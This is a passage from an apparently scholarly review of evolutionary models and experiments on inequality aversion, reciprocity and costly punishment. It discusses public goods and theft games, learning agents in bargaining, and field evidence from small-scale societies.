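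Berninghaus and colleagues also considered people who always have some concern for equality, so that $\varepsilon$ has a lower limit. Reciprocity then usually stops growing when people would start giving money away as dictators. Evolution favours maximum reciprocity and nearly equal divisions in both games only if the ultimatum game makes up at least 83% of encounters, and this threshold is higher when the limit on $\varepsilon$ is lower. An earlier model by Güth and Napel, which used a dislike of unequal payoffs instead of reciprocity, had a similar turning point at about 80%.

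In Sethi and Somanathan (2001), in *Preference evolution and reciprocity*, people respond to each other's character instead of to a particular act. They value the payoffs of sufficiently altruistic people positively and those of materialists, who care only about their own payoff, negatively. As Noeske reports their formula, person $i$ puts the following weight on person $j$'s payoff:

$$\frac{\alpha_i + \lambda(\alpha_j - \alpha_i)}{1+\lambda},$$

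where $\alpha$ measures altruism and $\lambda$ reciprocity. Someone with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 3$ puts a weight of 0.05 on a person like themselves and −0.1 on a materialist with $\alpha = 0$.

Sethi and Somanathan show that such preferences can invade a population of materialists, with or without assortment, in a class of games where each player's payoff depends on their own action and the total of all players' actions.

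To see why, suppose two people share a fishing ground, and each unit of effort brings in 12 units minus their combined effort. Two materialists each put in four units of effort and earn 16. A reciprocal person with the weights above wants to harm a materialist, so he fishes a little more. The materialist foresees this and fishes less.

| Pair | Reciprocal person earns | Materialist earns |
|---|---|---|
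| Two materialists | – | 16.0 |
| One of each | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| Two reciprocal people | 16.3 | – |

The reciprocal type does better than a materialist would against either opponent. Its hostility makes materialists fish less, and mild goodwill between two reciprocal people reduces overfishing. But both people have to know each other's preferences. If the materialist mistook the reciprocal person for another materialist and kept fishing at four units, the reciprocal person's extra effort would reduce their own earnings to slightly below 16.

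Hostility is advantageous in games where each player responds to more effort by the other with less of their own. Noeske, who also let reciprocity evolve, found that players in such games end up with a negative concern for each other. If more effort by one player encourages more by the other, the concern is positive.

Combining altruism with reciprocity can weaken punishment. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, modelled people with both motives. Someone who cares about everybody, including free riders, is less willing to hurt them. Free riders then have less to fear, and contributions may fall. The model is relevant to whether altruism could help sustain punishment, although it does not cover which preferences spread.

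The standard public goods game shows how this can happen. Suppose a person values each unit that others receive at $a$ units of their own money, but subtracts $b$ from that value if the recipient is a free rider. Punishing the free rider is worthwhile if $3(b-a) > 1$, so increasing $a$ from 0 to 0.2 raises the hostility needed, $b$, from 0.33 to 0.53. Contributing a unit costs 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total, so without a threat of punishment, people contribute only if $a$ is above 0.5. Altruism below that level weakens the threat without making anyone contribute voluntarily. Hwang and Bowles point to evidence that altruistic American students were less likely to punish low contributors.

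### Learning from a partner's behaviour

People who deal with each other repeatedly can learn how a partner behaves without knowing the partner's preferences. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell (2026) built this learning into a bargaining model. Two players simultaneously demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 of ten units. Each gets what they demanded if the demands total ten or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

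Selfish players care only about their own payoff. Fair-minded players have symmetric inequality aversion, so they subtract a quarter of the difference between the two payoffs from their own, whether they are ahead or behind. Players start with random expectations, keep the same partner for 50 rounds, and always choose the best reply to how often the partner has made each demand. Their average total earnings are as follows.

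| | Against a selfish partner | Against a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded player | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded players earn more against both types, so they take over under any rule that makes higher-earning types grow faster. In Torsell's simulations of populations of 200, they took over in 990 of 1,000 runs. The ten exceptions all started with very few fair-minded players.

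Fair-minded players benefit in two ways. First, they are reluctant to settle for 2.5 against a selfish partner. About 90% of mixed pairs split equally, but 7% settle on a division that favours the fair-minded player and only 2% on one that favours the selfish player. Second, two fair-minded players agree after about three rounds, compared with six for two selfish players, and waste less in failed bargains. Fair-minded players did even better when Torsell raised the weight on inequality from a quarter to one, as two of them would then agree on an equal split from the start.

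This is consistent with the general result about hidden preferences, because that result assumes that people meet strangers, whereas here the partner sees 50 rounds of behaviour and adjusts to it. Torsell reports that in a 2023 model by Kim and Lee, which had no such learning, inequality aversion evolved when players knew each other's type but not reliably when they were uncertain of it.

Torsell's result is also limited to one game and two types. The types earned almost the same when the unequal shares were four and six. The game has no separate punishment stage, although insisting on five against a partner who demands 7.5 has much the same effect as punishment, since both get nothing.

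### Learning rules in repeated dilemmas

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which the way people learn evolves. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, using strategies that depend on what both did in the previous round. Occasionally, a player considers a small random change to their strategy.

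A selfish learner accepts the change if it raises its own payoff. The other type of learner values fairness and efficiency. It mostly accepts changes that bring the two players' payoffs closer together when they are far apart, and changes that raise their sum when they are nearly equal.

In one test, cooperating cost one unit and gave the other player two. Pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs, and most ended up defecting. When one of the two learners valued fairness and efficiency, most pairs cooperated.

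McAvoy and colleagues explain how such a learner can change a selfish partner's behavior. When both defect, their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner tries to raise the total and starts to cooperate some of the time. This lowers the learner's own payoff at first. But by cooperating more after the partner has cooperated, the learner can make cooperation the partner's best reply. The learner's concern for fairness also keeps the partner from exploiting it for long.

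In some games, the total payoff is highest when players take turns cooperating. Pairs of selfish learners usually miss this pattern, while pairs with one fair learner usually find it. In the stag hunt, where both players gain from cooperating but neither wants to cooperate alone, even two fair learners sometimes get stuck in mutual defection, because their payoffs are already equal and neither can raise the total alone.

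Selfish learning still wins when learning rules evolve about as fast as strategies, but other rules can invade it in many of the classic two-player games if learning rules evolve more slowly. A fair learner needs time to change how a selfish partner plays, and under rapid selection its success would depend on its losses before that happens.

Like Hetzer and Sornette's agents, McAvoy and colleagues' fair learners try random changes, but they keep only those that serve their aims. Their preference for fairness therefore determines the direction in which their behaviour changes, not only when it stops changing.

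Other studies give every player the same preference and examine how well the group does. In Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, players on a grid give their neighbours' income a fixed weight. With very little random error, total income is highest when players value their neighbours' income as much as their own. This does not show that the preference would spread, because no player in the model can have a different one.

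Edward Hughes and colleagues took a similar approach with artificial agents in 2018. They added the two halves of Fehr and Schmidt's function to the rewards of agents that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds with many steps. In a game where someone had to clean a river before apples would grow, dislike of being ahead led agents to do their share of the cleaning. In a game where agents could pick an orchard bare, dislike of being behind led some of them to punish those who took too much. Hughes and colleagues chose these preferences themselves, whereas Jane Wang and colleagues let the agents' internal rewards evolve in a 2019 study. Cooperation did poorly when agents met at random and selection acted on each agent separately. It did better when cooperative agents met each other or the rewards evolved according to the group's success.

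### Agreement and disagreement about which preference wins

Hetzer and Sornette found that disadvantageous inequity aversion displaced each competing preference. Comparing this result with the other models is easier if we separate what people mind when they have less than others from what they mind when they have more.

| Model | What players know about each other | What spreads | Does the winner mind being ahead? |
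|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and Oechssler | How many of each type are in the group | Taste for rejecting unfair offers | No |
| Herold | The mix of preferences in the group | Taste for punishing defection | No |
| Berninghaus and colleagues | Each other's preferences | Strong reciprocity | Not enough to act on it |
| Sethi and Somanathan | Each other's preferences | Goodwill to altruists, hostility to materialists | Not as such |
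| Torsell | The partner's past demands | Dislike of unequal payoffs | Yes |
| McAvoy and colleagues | The partner's strategy | Concern for fairness and efficiency | Yes |

The vengeful responders in Huck and Oechssler's model, who object to unfairness only when it hurts them, come closest to Hetzer and Sornette's winner. The reciprocal people who evolve in the two games of Berninghaus and colleagues also behave as if they minded only being behind. Someone with a high $\alpha$ and a $\beta$ of zero in Fehr and Schmidt's function would act much like them, rejecting low offers and keeping everything as a dictator. One therefore cannot distinguish reciprocity from a one-sided dislike of inequality by looking at behavior in these two games.

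Torsell's model is harder to reconcile with Hetzer and Sornette's results, because symmetric inequality aversion wins in it. But much of the advantage of inequality-averse players over selfish partners comes from refusing a low share, and Torsell did not test a type that dislikes only being behind. Such a type might do as well or better. Dislike of being ahead may still help pairs agree quickly, since it discourages both players from demanding 7.5.

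Other results favour reciprocity over inequality aversion. Herold's punishers respond to what the proposer did, not to a difference in earnings. Sethi and Somanathan's reciprocal people treat altruists and materialists differently even if the two earn the same, which an inequality-averse person could not do. This discrimination lets the reciprocal type gain from both.

None of these models tests the distinction between inequality and inequity, on which Hetzer and Sornette's result depends. In the ultimatum game and in Torsell's bargaining game, nobody contributes anything beforehand, so an equal share and a share in proportion to contributions are the same. The models support the view that minding one's own disadvantage can be beneficial, but not the narrower claim that people should compare profits with contributions.

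They also differ from Hetzer and Sornette's model in why the preference prevails. In them, vengeful and reciprocal people gain because others expect them to punish and so treat them better. In Hetzer and Sornette's simulation, agents form no expectations, and disadvantageous inequity aversion prevails largely because agents who have it keep traits that work. Anonymous strangers in the laboratory cannot see each other's preferences, but they do form expectations about punishment, as the immediate jump in contributions in Zurich showed. Those expectations concern the group as a whole, which is the kind of knowledge assumed by Huck and Oechssler, and by Herold.

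## What moves people to punish

In evolutionary models, selection can favour either a dislike of earning less than others or a wish to pay back unkind treatment. Both motives lead people to punish free riders. Because free riding creates inequality and punishment usually reduces it, an observer cannot tell whether a punisher wants to equalise payoffs, harm the free rider or both, as Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026) point out in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*. Someone who punishes to uphold a norm of contributing would behave the same way.

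In the standard game the overlap is exact. Everyone gets the same return from the project, so before punishment the difference between two players' profits is

$$\pi_j - \pi_i = m_i - m_j.$$

In 2005, James Fowler, Tim Johnson and Oleg Smirnov reanalysed the data from Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment. They argued that a preference for equality explained punishment better than anger at free riders, because players seemed readier to punish high earners than low contributors. Fehr and Gächter published a reply. The dispute is hard to settle with these data because a player who contributed 8 units less than another group member earned 8 units more. The lowest contributor in a group therefore always earned the most, so any difference between the effects of high earnings and low contributions has to come from comparing different groups or rounds.

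We can't infer people's motive from the amount they spend on punishment either. Suppose three players contribute the same amount and a fourth contributes $d$ units less. Each punisher spends a quarter of the shortfall, the median in Hetzer and Sornette's data.

| Contributors who punish | Where the free rider ends up relative to each punisher |
|---|---|
| 1 | $d/2$ ahead |
| 2 | $d/4$ behind |
| 3 | $d$ behind |

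Players choose their punishment without knowing who else will punish, so someone who spends a quarter of the shortfall may want to narrow the earnings gap, close it, or leave the free rider with much less than they have. A model that reproduces this figure can therefore still be wrong about why people punish.

Raihani and Bshary (2019) argue in *Punishment* that people who punish to deter cheats should respond mainly to their own losses, while people who punish to restore equality or to compete should respond to the difference in payoffs. To tell these motives apart, an experiment has to include cases where being cheated does not leave the victim poorer than the cheat.

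### Thieves who end up poorer than their victims

*Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2012) reports an experiment using a game of theft. The researchers recruited 560 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paired them for a single anonymous encounter. One player in each pair started with 70 cents, and the other could steal 20 cents of it. The victim could then pay 10 cents to take 30 from the thief.

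Raihani and McAuliffe ran an experiment in which players could punish a partner who had the chance to steal from them. The victim always lost the same amount, but the thief's starting money varied, so after a theft the victim had 50 cents and the thief had 30, 50 or 90. Theft increased punishment only when the thief ended up richer than the victim. Overall, 24.4% of players punished a partner who had stolen, and 11.7% punished a partner who had not. Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that people punish because they dislike being worse off, and found no sign that they punish to retaliate for losses.

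The finding of no revenge is the less certain half of this result. Only 280 people made punishment decisions across six conditions, fewer than 50 in each. If theft had doubled the share of punishers from 10% to 20% when the thief stayed poorer, an experiment of this size would usually have missed it.

A much larger experiment did find that people punish out of revenge. Bone and Raihani (2015), in an article whose title names revenge and equality as joint motives, recruited 4,912 Americans for a similar game, in which victims could choose how much to spend on punishing the thief. Each 5 cents spent took 15 cents from the thief for some victims and only 5 for others.

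| The partner | Three cents destroyed per cent spent | One cent destroyed per cent spent |
|---|---|---|
| Did not steal | 4% | 3% |
| Stole but ended up no richer than the victim | 19% | 6% |
| Stole and ended up richer | 34% | 10% |

In the middle column, theft alone raises punishment by 15 percentage points, and ending up poorer than the thief adds another 15. By this measure, the two motives matter about equally. Fehr and Schmidt's function can explain only the second increase, because a victim who has as much as the thief, or more, would be paying to create or widen a gap between them.

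When the thief was richer than the punisher and each cent spent on punishment cost the thief three cents, punishers most often chose the amount that made the two payoffs equal. They did so about as often when equality was expensive as when it was cheap. When the thief was no richer, punishers most often chose the harshest punishment available, which fits revenge better than a concern for equality.

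Punishers who made the equalising choice spent half the gap, since each 5 cents spent closed it by 10. Hetzer and Sornette's formula for the propensity to punish also gives one half for pairs at an effectiveness of 3. In pairs, both rules require spending $1/(r-1)$ per unit of difference, where $r$ is the effectiveness. A wish for equal payoffs would therefore produce the predicted amount even if people had evolved no disposition of the kind the formula describes.

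The two theft experiments seemed to give conflicting results about revenge, and the difference turned out to be due to who took part. In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016) repeated the game with 2,400 people, mostly from the United States and India. They varied the initial sums and found that neither the sums nor the relative price of punishment explained the difference.

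Punishment differed by country. Among Americans, 11% punished a thief who ended up no richer than themselves, and 27% punished one who ended up richer. They rarely punished anyone who hadn't stolen. Among Indians, the shares were 19% and 50%, but they punished non-thieves about as often as thieves who ended up no richer. Theft therefore didn't increase punishment in the Indian sample unless it left the thief richer than the punisher.

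Of the punishers in the 2012 experiment whom Bone and colleagues could identify as Indian or American, more than half were Indian. Among these Indians, 16% had punished someone who did not steal, compared with 3% of the Americans. Combining the two groups had hidden the Americans' response to theft. The estimates for India remain rough because the newer experiment had only 176 Indian punishers. Still, a preference inferred by fitting a model to one population may describe another badly, and all of Hetzer and Sornette's data come from Zurich and Boston.

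### Punishment that cannot close the gap

If people punish only to reduce inequality, they should stop when punishment costs them as much as it costs the target. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in 2005 with groups of three who played a cooperation game once. In one treatment, punishers could not change the difference between their own payoff and the target's. Cooperators still punished defectors, and spent more on it than they did when punishment could reduce the difference. Some defectors punished cooperators, but only when this could improve their own relative position.

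Fehr and Schmidt's function cannot explain why the cooperators punished. When each unit spent on punishment destroys one unit of the defector's payoff, a cooperator who punishes alone stays just as far behind the defector and falls behind the other cooperator, so utility changes by $-1 - \alpha/2$ per unit spent. If the other cooperator has already punished, joining in reduces an unwanted lead over that person, but the change is still $-1 + \beta/2$, which is negative because $\beta$ is below 1.

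Someone who dislikes inequality across the whole group might still punish, even if doing so doesn't narrow their own gap with the defector. Suppose two cooperators have 10 units each and a defector has 20. If one cooperator spends 3 units to destroy 3 of the defector's, the payoffs become 7, 10 and 17. The punisher is still 10 units behind the defector, but the standard deviation of the three payoffs falls from 4.7 to 4.2. Bone and Raihani point out that this motive could explain punishment in groups of three but not in pairs, where equal losses leave the only gap unchanged.

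Even when punishment could not equalise payoffs, 10% of victims paid to punish a richer thief, compared with 3% who paid to punish a partner who had not stolen. The fall from 34% to 10% may not be due only to egalitarian motives, because revenge also costs more in this condition. Someone who values each cent of the thief's loss at half a cent would gain from spending a cent to destroy three, but lose from spending a cent to destroy one.

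Victims who were not behind had no disadvantage to remove, so their behaviour helps separate the effect of price from the desire for equality. Their rate of punishment fell from 19% to 6% at the higher price, a drop of about two thirds. Among victims who were behind, it fell by about 70%. The similar drops suggest that most of the decline came from the higher price and little from the lost chance to equalise. The comparison is approximate because few people punished at the higher price.

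Price may also explain why some punishers stop at equality, since they may be weighing their anger against the cost of punishing further. In a 2010 study by Daniel Houser and Erte Xiao, harsher punishment cost no more, and people who had been treated unfairly most often punished as hard as they could, leaving the other person with less than they had. But this would not easily explain why Bone and Raihani's punishers chose the equalising amount as often when it was expensive as when it was cheap.

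Intentions also affect punishment. Several studies that Bone and Raihani review found that people sometimes punish others for unequal outcomes that arose by chance or accident, but do so more often when the other person caused them deliberately. If a model's agents respond only to contributions and profits, they react to an accident and a deliberate theft in the same way.

### Inequality without wrongdoing

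To measure how much inequality alone provokes people, an experiment needs some participants to be richer than others without having harmed anyone. In 2007, Christopher Dawes and colleagues put people in groups of four and randomly gave each member a different income. Each could then pay one unit to raise or lower another member's income by three. People tended to lower the highest incomes and raise the lowest. A 2009 study by an overlapping team found that people who did this more were also more willing to punish free riders in a public goods game.

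Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, interprets the first result differently. Everyone in the group could help the others at a favourable rate, so refusing to help might count as a kind of free riding. Participants may have taken from the rich because they expected the rich to give little. Marczyk has a similar reservation about experiments in which children turn down a larger reward for another child, even though they lose their own smaller reward by doing so. The children may be objecting to the experimenter who proposed the division.

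Marczyk's experiment varied whether the other person's action hurt the participant. Each of the 309 American participants started with 100 points and was paired with a fictitious partner who had the same number or fewer. Depending on the condition, the partner took 20 points from the participant, destroyed 20 of the participant's points without gaining anything, or gained 20 points without anyone losing any. Participants could then deduct 30 points from the partner without giving up any of their own.

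| What the partner did | Partner still poorer | Now equal | Partner now richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took 20 points | 39% | 47% | 75% |
| Destroyed 20 points | 53% | 51% | 63% |
| Gained 20 points harmlessly | 19% | 14% | 18% |

People punished partners who took points from them at every level of inequality. When the partner had taken nothing, they punished little, and they did not punish more as the partner became richer. Having less than the partner made a statistically clear difference to punishment only when the partner had taken points.

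Inequality aversion does not easily explain the result in the bottom right cell. The partner had 120 points to the participant's 100, and a free deduction would have left the partner with 90, turning the participant's 20-point disadvantage into a 10-point advantage. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so anyone who minds being behind at all ($\alpha$ above zero) should have made the deduction. That is 70% of people in their 1999 distribution, but only 18% of participants made it. The model predicts too few deductions when the partner had taken points and was still poorer. Deducting then widened the participant's lead from 40 to 70 points, but 39% did it anyway.

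With about 35 people in each cell, the experiment could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. The deduction also reduced inequality by 30 points when the partner had become richer by taking points, but by only 10 in the other two cells where the partner was richer. Some of the extra punishment for taking may therefore reflect a concern for equality. And because punishing was free, the shares who punished don't show how many people would have paid to do so.

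Deutchman, Bračič and colleagues (2020) tested the same question in a pre-registered experiment with 2,426 Americans and stated their finding in the title, *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion*. In one condition, instead of a chance to steal, one player had a chance to give the other money at no personal cost. If the player refused, the money vanished. *The urge to punish is not only about revenge*, an article in The Conversation by members of the team, compares this with a friend who takes two slices of pizza and saves you only one. Some people punished even though nobody had stolen from them, and they did so more often when they had less than the other player, though the effect of inequality was small.

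However, refusing to give a gift that costs nothing is unkind, and someone who wants to repay unkindness has a reason to punish it. Even this small effect may therefore not come from inequality alone. Marczyk's case of a harmless gain is closer to inequality without wrongdoing, and the effect there was too small to detect.

These results count against the claim that people punish out of disadvantageous inequity aversion, the preference that prevailed in Hetzer and Sornette's simulations. An agent with this preference is dissatisfied if it contributed as much as its partner and earned less. Nobody contributed anything in Marczyk's experiment, so contributions were equal. The preference would therefore make a participant dissatisfied when a partner harmlessly became richer, but not when a thief stole from the participant and was still the poorer of the two. Yet people seldom punished the lucky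 partner and often punished the poorer thief. The results are compatible with the simulations, because an agent's preference there only prompts random changes in its traits.

*The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* (2024) reports that onlookers who saw one person wrong another were more likely to help the victim than to punish the wrongdoer. Both responses narrow the gap between victim and wrongdoer equally, but punishing also lowers the payoff of someone who may be richer than the onlooker. Inequality aversion alone would therefore favour punishing, unless people dislike being ahead more than they dislike being behind. The paper explains the preference for helping by proposing that people also care about the total payoff, which punishment reduces.

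### Whether measured preferences predict punishment

If inequality aversion drives punishment, people who show more of it elsewhere should punish more. Andersson and colleagues tested this with 320 participants in Nice, who first made a series of choices about dividing money that showed whether they preferred equal payoffs or a larger total. Participants then played a public goods game once, in groups of four, without knowing that a punishment stage would follow. Each unit spent on punishment destroyed three.

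Attitudes to retaliation predicted punishment of low contributors, but measured inequality aversion did not. The simple correlation between inequality aversion and punishment was slightly negative ($-0.17$), but the relationship disappeared once the analysis compared all the types of preference.

Before the punishment stage, half of the groups had a tax that took the same proportion from everyone and returned the money in equal shares. If people punish to reduce inequality, they should punish less after such a tax, but the total amount of punishment did not change significantly. However, the tax reduced inequality without eliminating it, so an inequality-averse player would still have had some reason to punish.

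The tax did affect whom players punished in groups with very unequal endowments. Without the tax, each extra 100 units that a low contributor held drew about 3.1 more units of punishment from another player. With the tax, the increase was 0.7 units, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Andersson and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they treat the result as a sign that inequality may matter when it is severe. The result suggests that inequality affects which free riders people punish more than it affects whether they punish at all.

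This null result also depends on how preferences were measured. A person's choice between equal shares and a larger total may reveal little about how they feel when someone has just exploited them. The 2009 study that did find a link measured egalitarianism in a game where people paid to reduce others' incomes. That game is much closer to punishment, so the link might reflect a general willingness to harm others as well as a preference for equality.

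The largest attempt to sort people by their motives for punishing suggests that inequality matters more. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, asked 2,010 British and American adults to play six versions of the theft game. In three versions, the theft left the thief still poorer than the victim, equally well off or richer. In the other three, a computer chose whether the theft took place, punishment destroyed only as much as it cost, or the thief robbed a third person. In each version, participants decided whether to punish a thief and whether to punish someone who had not stolen.

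Claessens and colleagues worked out which decisions each motive would produce, then counted the people whose decisions matched each pattern exactly. The counts below combine the two countries and group similar patterns.

| Pattern of decisions | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never punished | 873 | 43% |
| Punished only where it reduced inequality | 265 | 13% |
| Punished theft as deterrence, norm enforcement or revenge would require | 50 | 2% |
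| Punished to get ahead or improve relative position | 6 | 0.3% |
| Fitted none of the patterns | 816 | 41% |

Among the people who punished and fitted a pattern, five times as many were concerned with inequality as responded to the theft itself. The definitions favour inequality, which may be why this result appears to reverse Deutchman and colleagues' conclusion. To count as vengeful, a person had to punish even when a unit spent destroyed only one. Someone who wanted revenge but found that too expensive would have punished the thief in four of the games and matched none of the patterns. People who punished every theft in all six games, a fairly common choice, also went unclassified. Someone with a mild taste for revenge who acted on it only when the thief became richer would have counted as inequality averse.

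In a statistical model that allowed for occasional mistakes, the egalitarian pattern was also the most common among punishers. Support for the egalitarian pattern weakened when Claessens and colleagues added a pattern they had not anticipated, in which people punished only the thief who robbed a third person.

Participants who divided money more prosocially were more likely to follow the egalitarian pattern, but also more likely never to punish. Knowing that someone cares about others therefore does not tell us whether they will punish. Hetzer and Sornette's rule that every agent punishes every shortfall also fits poorly with the 43% who never punished.

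### Confused and competitive punishers

All of these interpretations assume that people understand the game and that punishing reflects some concern for fairness. Maxwell Burton-Chellew has challenged both assumptions. In a 2016 study with Claire El Mouden and Stuart West, people who knew they were playing a public goods game with computers showed much the same patterns of contribution as people playing with humans. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income contributed more. Contributing to a game with computers benefits no other person, so some apparent generosity must come from confusion.

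In a 2021 experiment by Burton-Chellew and Claire Guérin, a minority of the 420 participants were immune to punishment but played alongside people who were not, and who contributed a lot. The immune players learned to contribute less on average, yet many of them continued to punish. If contributing and punishing both came from one altruistic disposition, these players should have kept contributing among such cooperative people.

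Such players punish hypocritically, which agents in Hetzer and Sornette's model cannot do because they punish only those who contributed less than themselves. The result also weighs against models in which people inherit contributing and punishing as a single trait. It does not show that all punishers are selfish. A person can be angry at free riders and still free ride when it is safe, and anyone who gains from other people's contributions has a reason to want those contributions to continue.

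Confusion is unlikely to explain most of the punishment in the theft games. Confused players should punish more or less at random, but only 3% to 4% of the American participants in Bone and Raihani's study punished a partner who had done nothing, compared with 34% who punished a thief who had become richer. Disbelief may be a bigger concern than confusion in online experiments. Only 62% of participants in Claessens and colleagues' experiment said they believed that their decisions had real consequences for others.

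If people punish to improve their relative position, players in a two-person game should punish more when each unit spent destroys three of their partner's units than when it destroys one, whether or not the partner has stolen. The punisher gains two units relative to the partner in the first case and none in the second. Americans in Bone and Raihani's experiment did not fit this prediction, since they punished non-thieves at almost the same low rate in both cases. The Indian participants' readiness to punish innocent partners fits better, but Bone and colleagues did not run the game in India with punishment that destroyed only one unit.

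Hetzer and Sornette's algebra assumes that people maximise relative profit. In pairs, someone who did this would punish everybody whenever punishment took more from the target than it cost the punisher. Claessens and colleagues included this pattern in their test, and only four of their 2,010 participants followed it exactly. People may still compare payoffs, but very few seem to do so in the way the derivation requires.

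People who are punished seem to judge the punisher's motives by how harsh the punishment is. *Severity over source* (2026) found that they attributed more competitive motives to harsher punishers, but that whether the punisher was the victim or a bystander made no significant difference. Punishment meant to be fair can therefore look like an attempt to get ahead.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

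Knowing what moves people to punish in the laboratory would not show whether such punishment sustains cooperation elsewhere. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?*, distinguishes two readings of the experiments. On the narrow reading, which Guala accepts, they measure people's attitudes by letting people express them. On the wide reading, they reproduce the process that keeps people cooperating in real life. Guala argues that the field evidence does not support the wide reading.

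People in small societies without a central authority punish mostly by gossip, ridicule and exclusion, which require little sacrifice from the punisher. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. About 8% had bad consequences for the punishers, under a broad definition that included broken friendships and the loss of a group member. Physical confrontation occurred in 2% and never caused serious injury. None of the cases that went badly for the punishers concerned free riding or food sharing. Wiessner took her findings as cautious support for costly punishment, while Guala puts the material losses at close to zero.

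Guala also retells a case from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's work with the Mbuti of central Africa, who hunt by driving animals into a line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of the others and caught the first animal. The rest of the group mocked him, called a meeting and suggested that he was free to leave. Cephu's small band could not hunt alone, so he apologised and gave up the meat, which the other families ate. Someone later took him food.

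Cephu's punishment differed from punishment in the laboratory in several ways. The group acted together, so no individual bore the burden or faced Cephu's anger alone. They took the meat and used it, whereas experimental punishment destroys what it takes. And Cephu had to go on living with them. Hunters could have joined in because they disliked inequality, wanted revenge or wanted to protect the rules of the hunt, so the episode is no better than the public goods game at separating these motives.

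Larger communities often arrange for punishers to profit. From the thirteenth century until Napoleon abolished the system, villages in the Trentino region of northern Italy adopted charters to protect their common pastures. Guards watched for rule-breakers and kept a third of each fine, which gave them a reason to punish even if they had no other-regarding preferences. Elinor Ostrom found similar institutions in many countries, with paid monitoring and fines that started small.

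Guala suggests that people readily pay to punish in experiments because they usually have no other way to show disapproval and because anonymity protects them from revenge. In experiments where punished participants can retaliate, they do so after about a quarter of punishments, and punishment no longer increases cooperation. Like Fehr and Henrich, Guala does not accept that participants are merely applying habits from repeated encounters.

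Simon Gächter, one of several researchers who replied in the same issue of the journal, argued that effective punishment should rarely be seen in the field because the threat of it is enough. Similarly, in Hetzer and Sornette's simulation, heavier punishment leads to less spending on punishment. Deterrence would explain why costly punishment is uncommon, but not why people who do deal with a free rider usually choose a response that requires less sacrifice.

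Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Peter Richerson replied that punishment can be coordinated and still be costly. Mathew and Boyd had studied 88 raids by the Turkana, East African herders with no central government, who raided in parties of several hundred men. Warriors who deserted or showed cowardice faced fines and beatings from their community. The Turkana therefore punished free riders on a large scale, among people who were often neither relatives nor everyday companions. But the community decided on the punishment together, so this evidence supports models of coordinated punishment better than models in which each person acts alone.

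Guala also noted that nobody had yet run a natural field experiment on costly punishment, in which people do not know they are taking part. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis published one the same year. In the main underground station in Athens, actors broke two everyday norms in front of passengers who were unlikely to meet them again. A minority of passengers reprimanded them, and passengers were less likely to object when the actors broke the better-known norm. In a 2014 experiment with Bettina Rockenbach, the two researchers found that strangers were less likely to confront someone who had broken a norm when they could withhold help instead.

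In a 2020 study led by Catherine Molho, 257 people reported 1,507 norm violations from their daily lives. They were more likely to confront the offender when they were the victim and when they had more power. Being the victim also matters in the theft games, but people hardly differ in power in an anonymous experiment where everyone can punish at the same rate.

Field studies confirm that some people confront strangers without any prospect of reward, but they give no reason to think that people do so as often, or sacrifice as much to do it, as in the laboratory. Hetzer and Sornette's agents can respond to a free rider only by paying to reduce the free rider's profit. A person outside the laboratory can complain, gossip, refuse help, leave or wait for others to act. When none of these is possible, the estimated propensity to punish may combine several motives that people would otherwise express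 in different ways.
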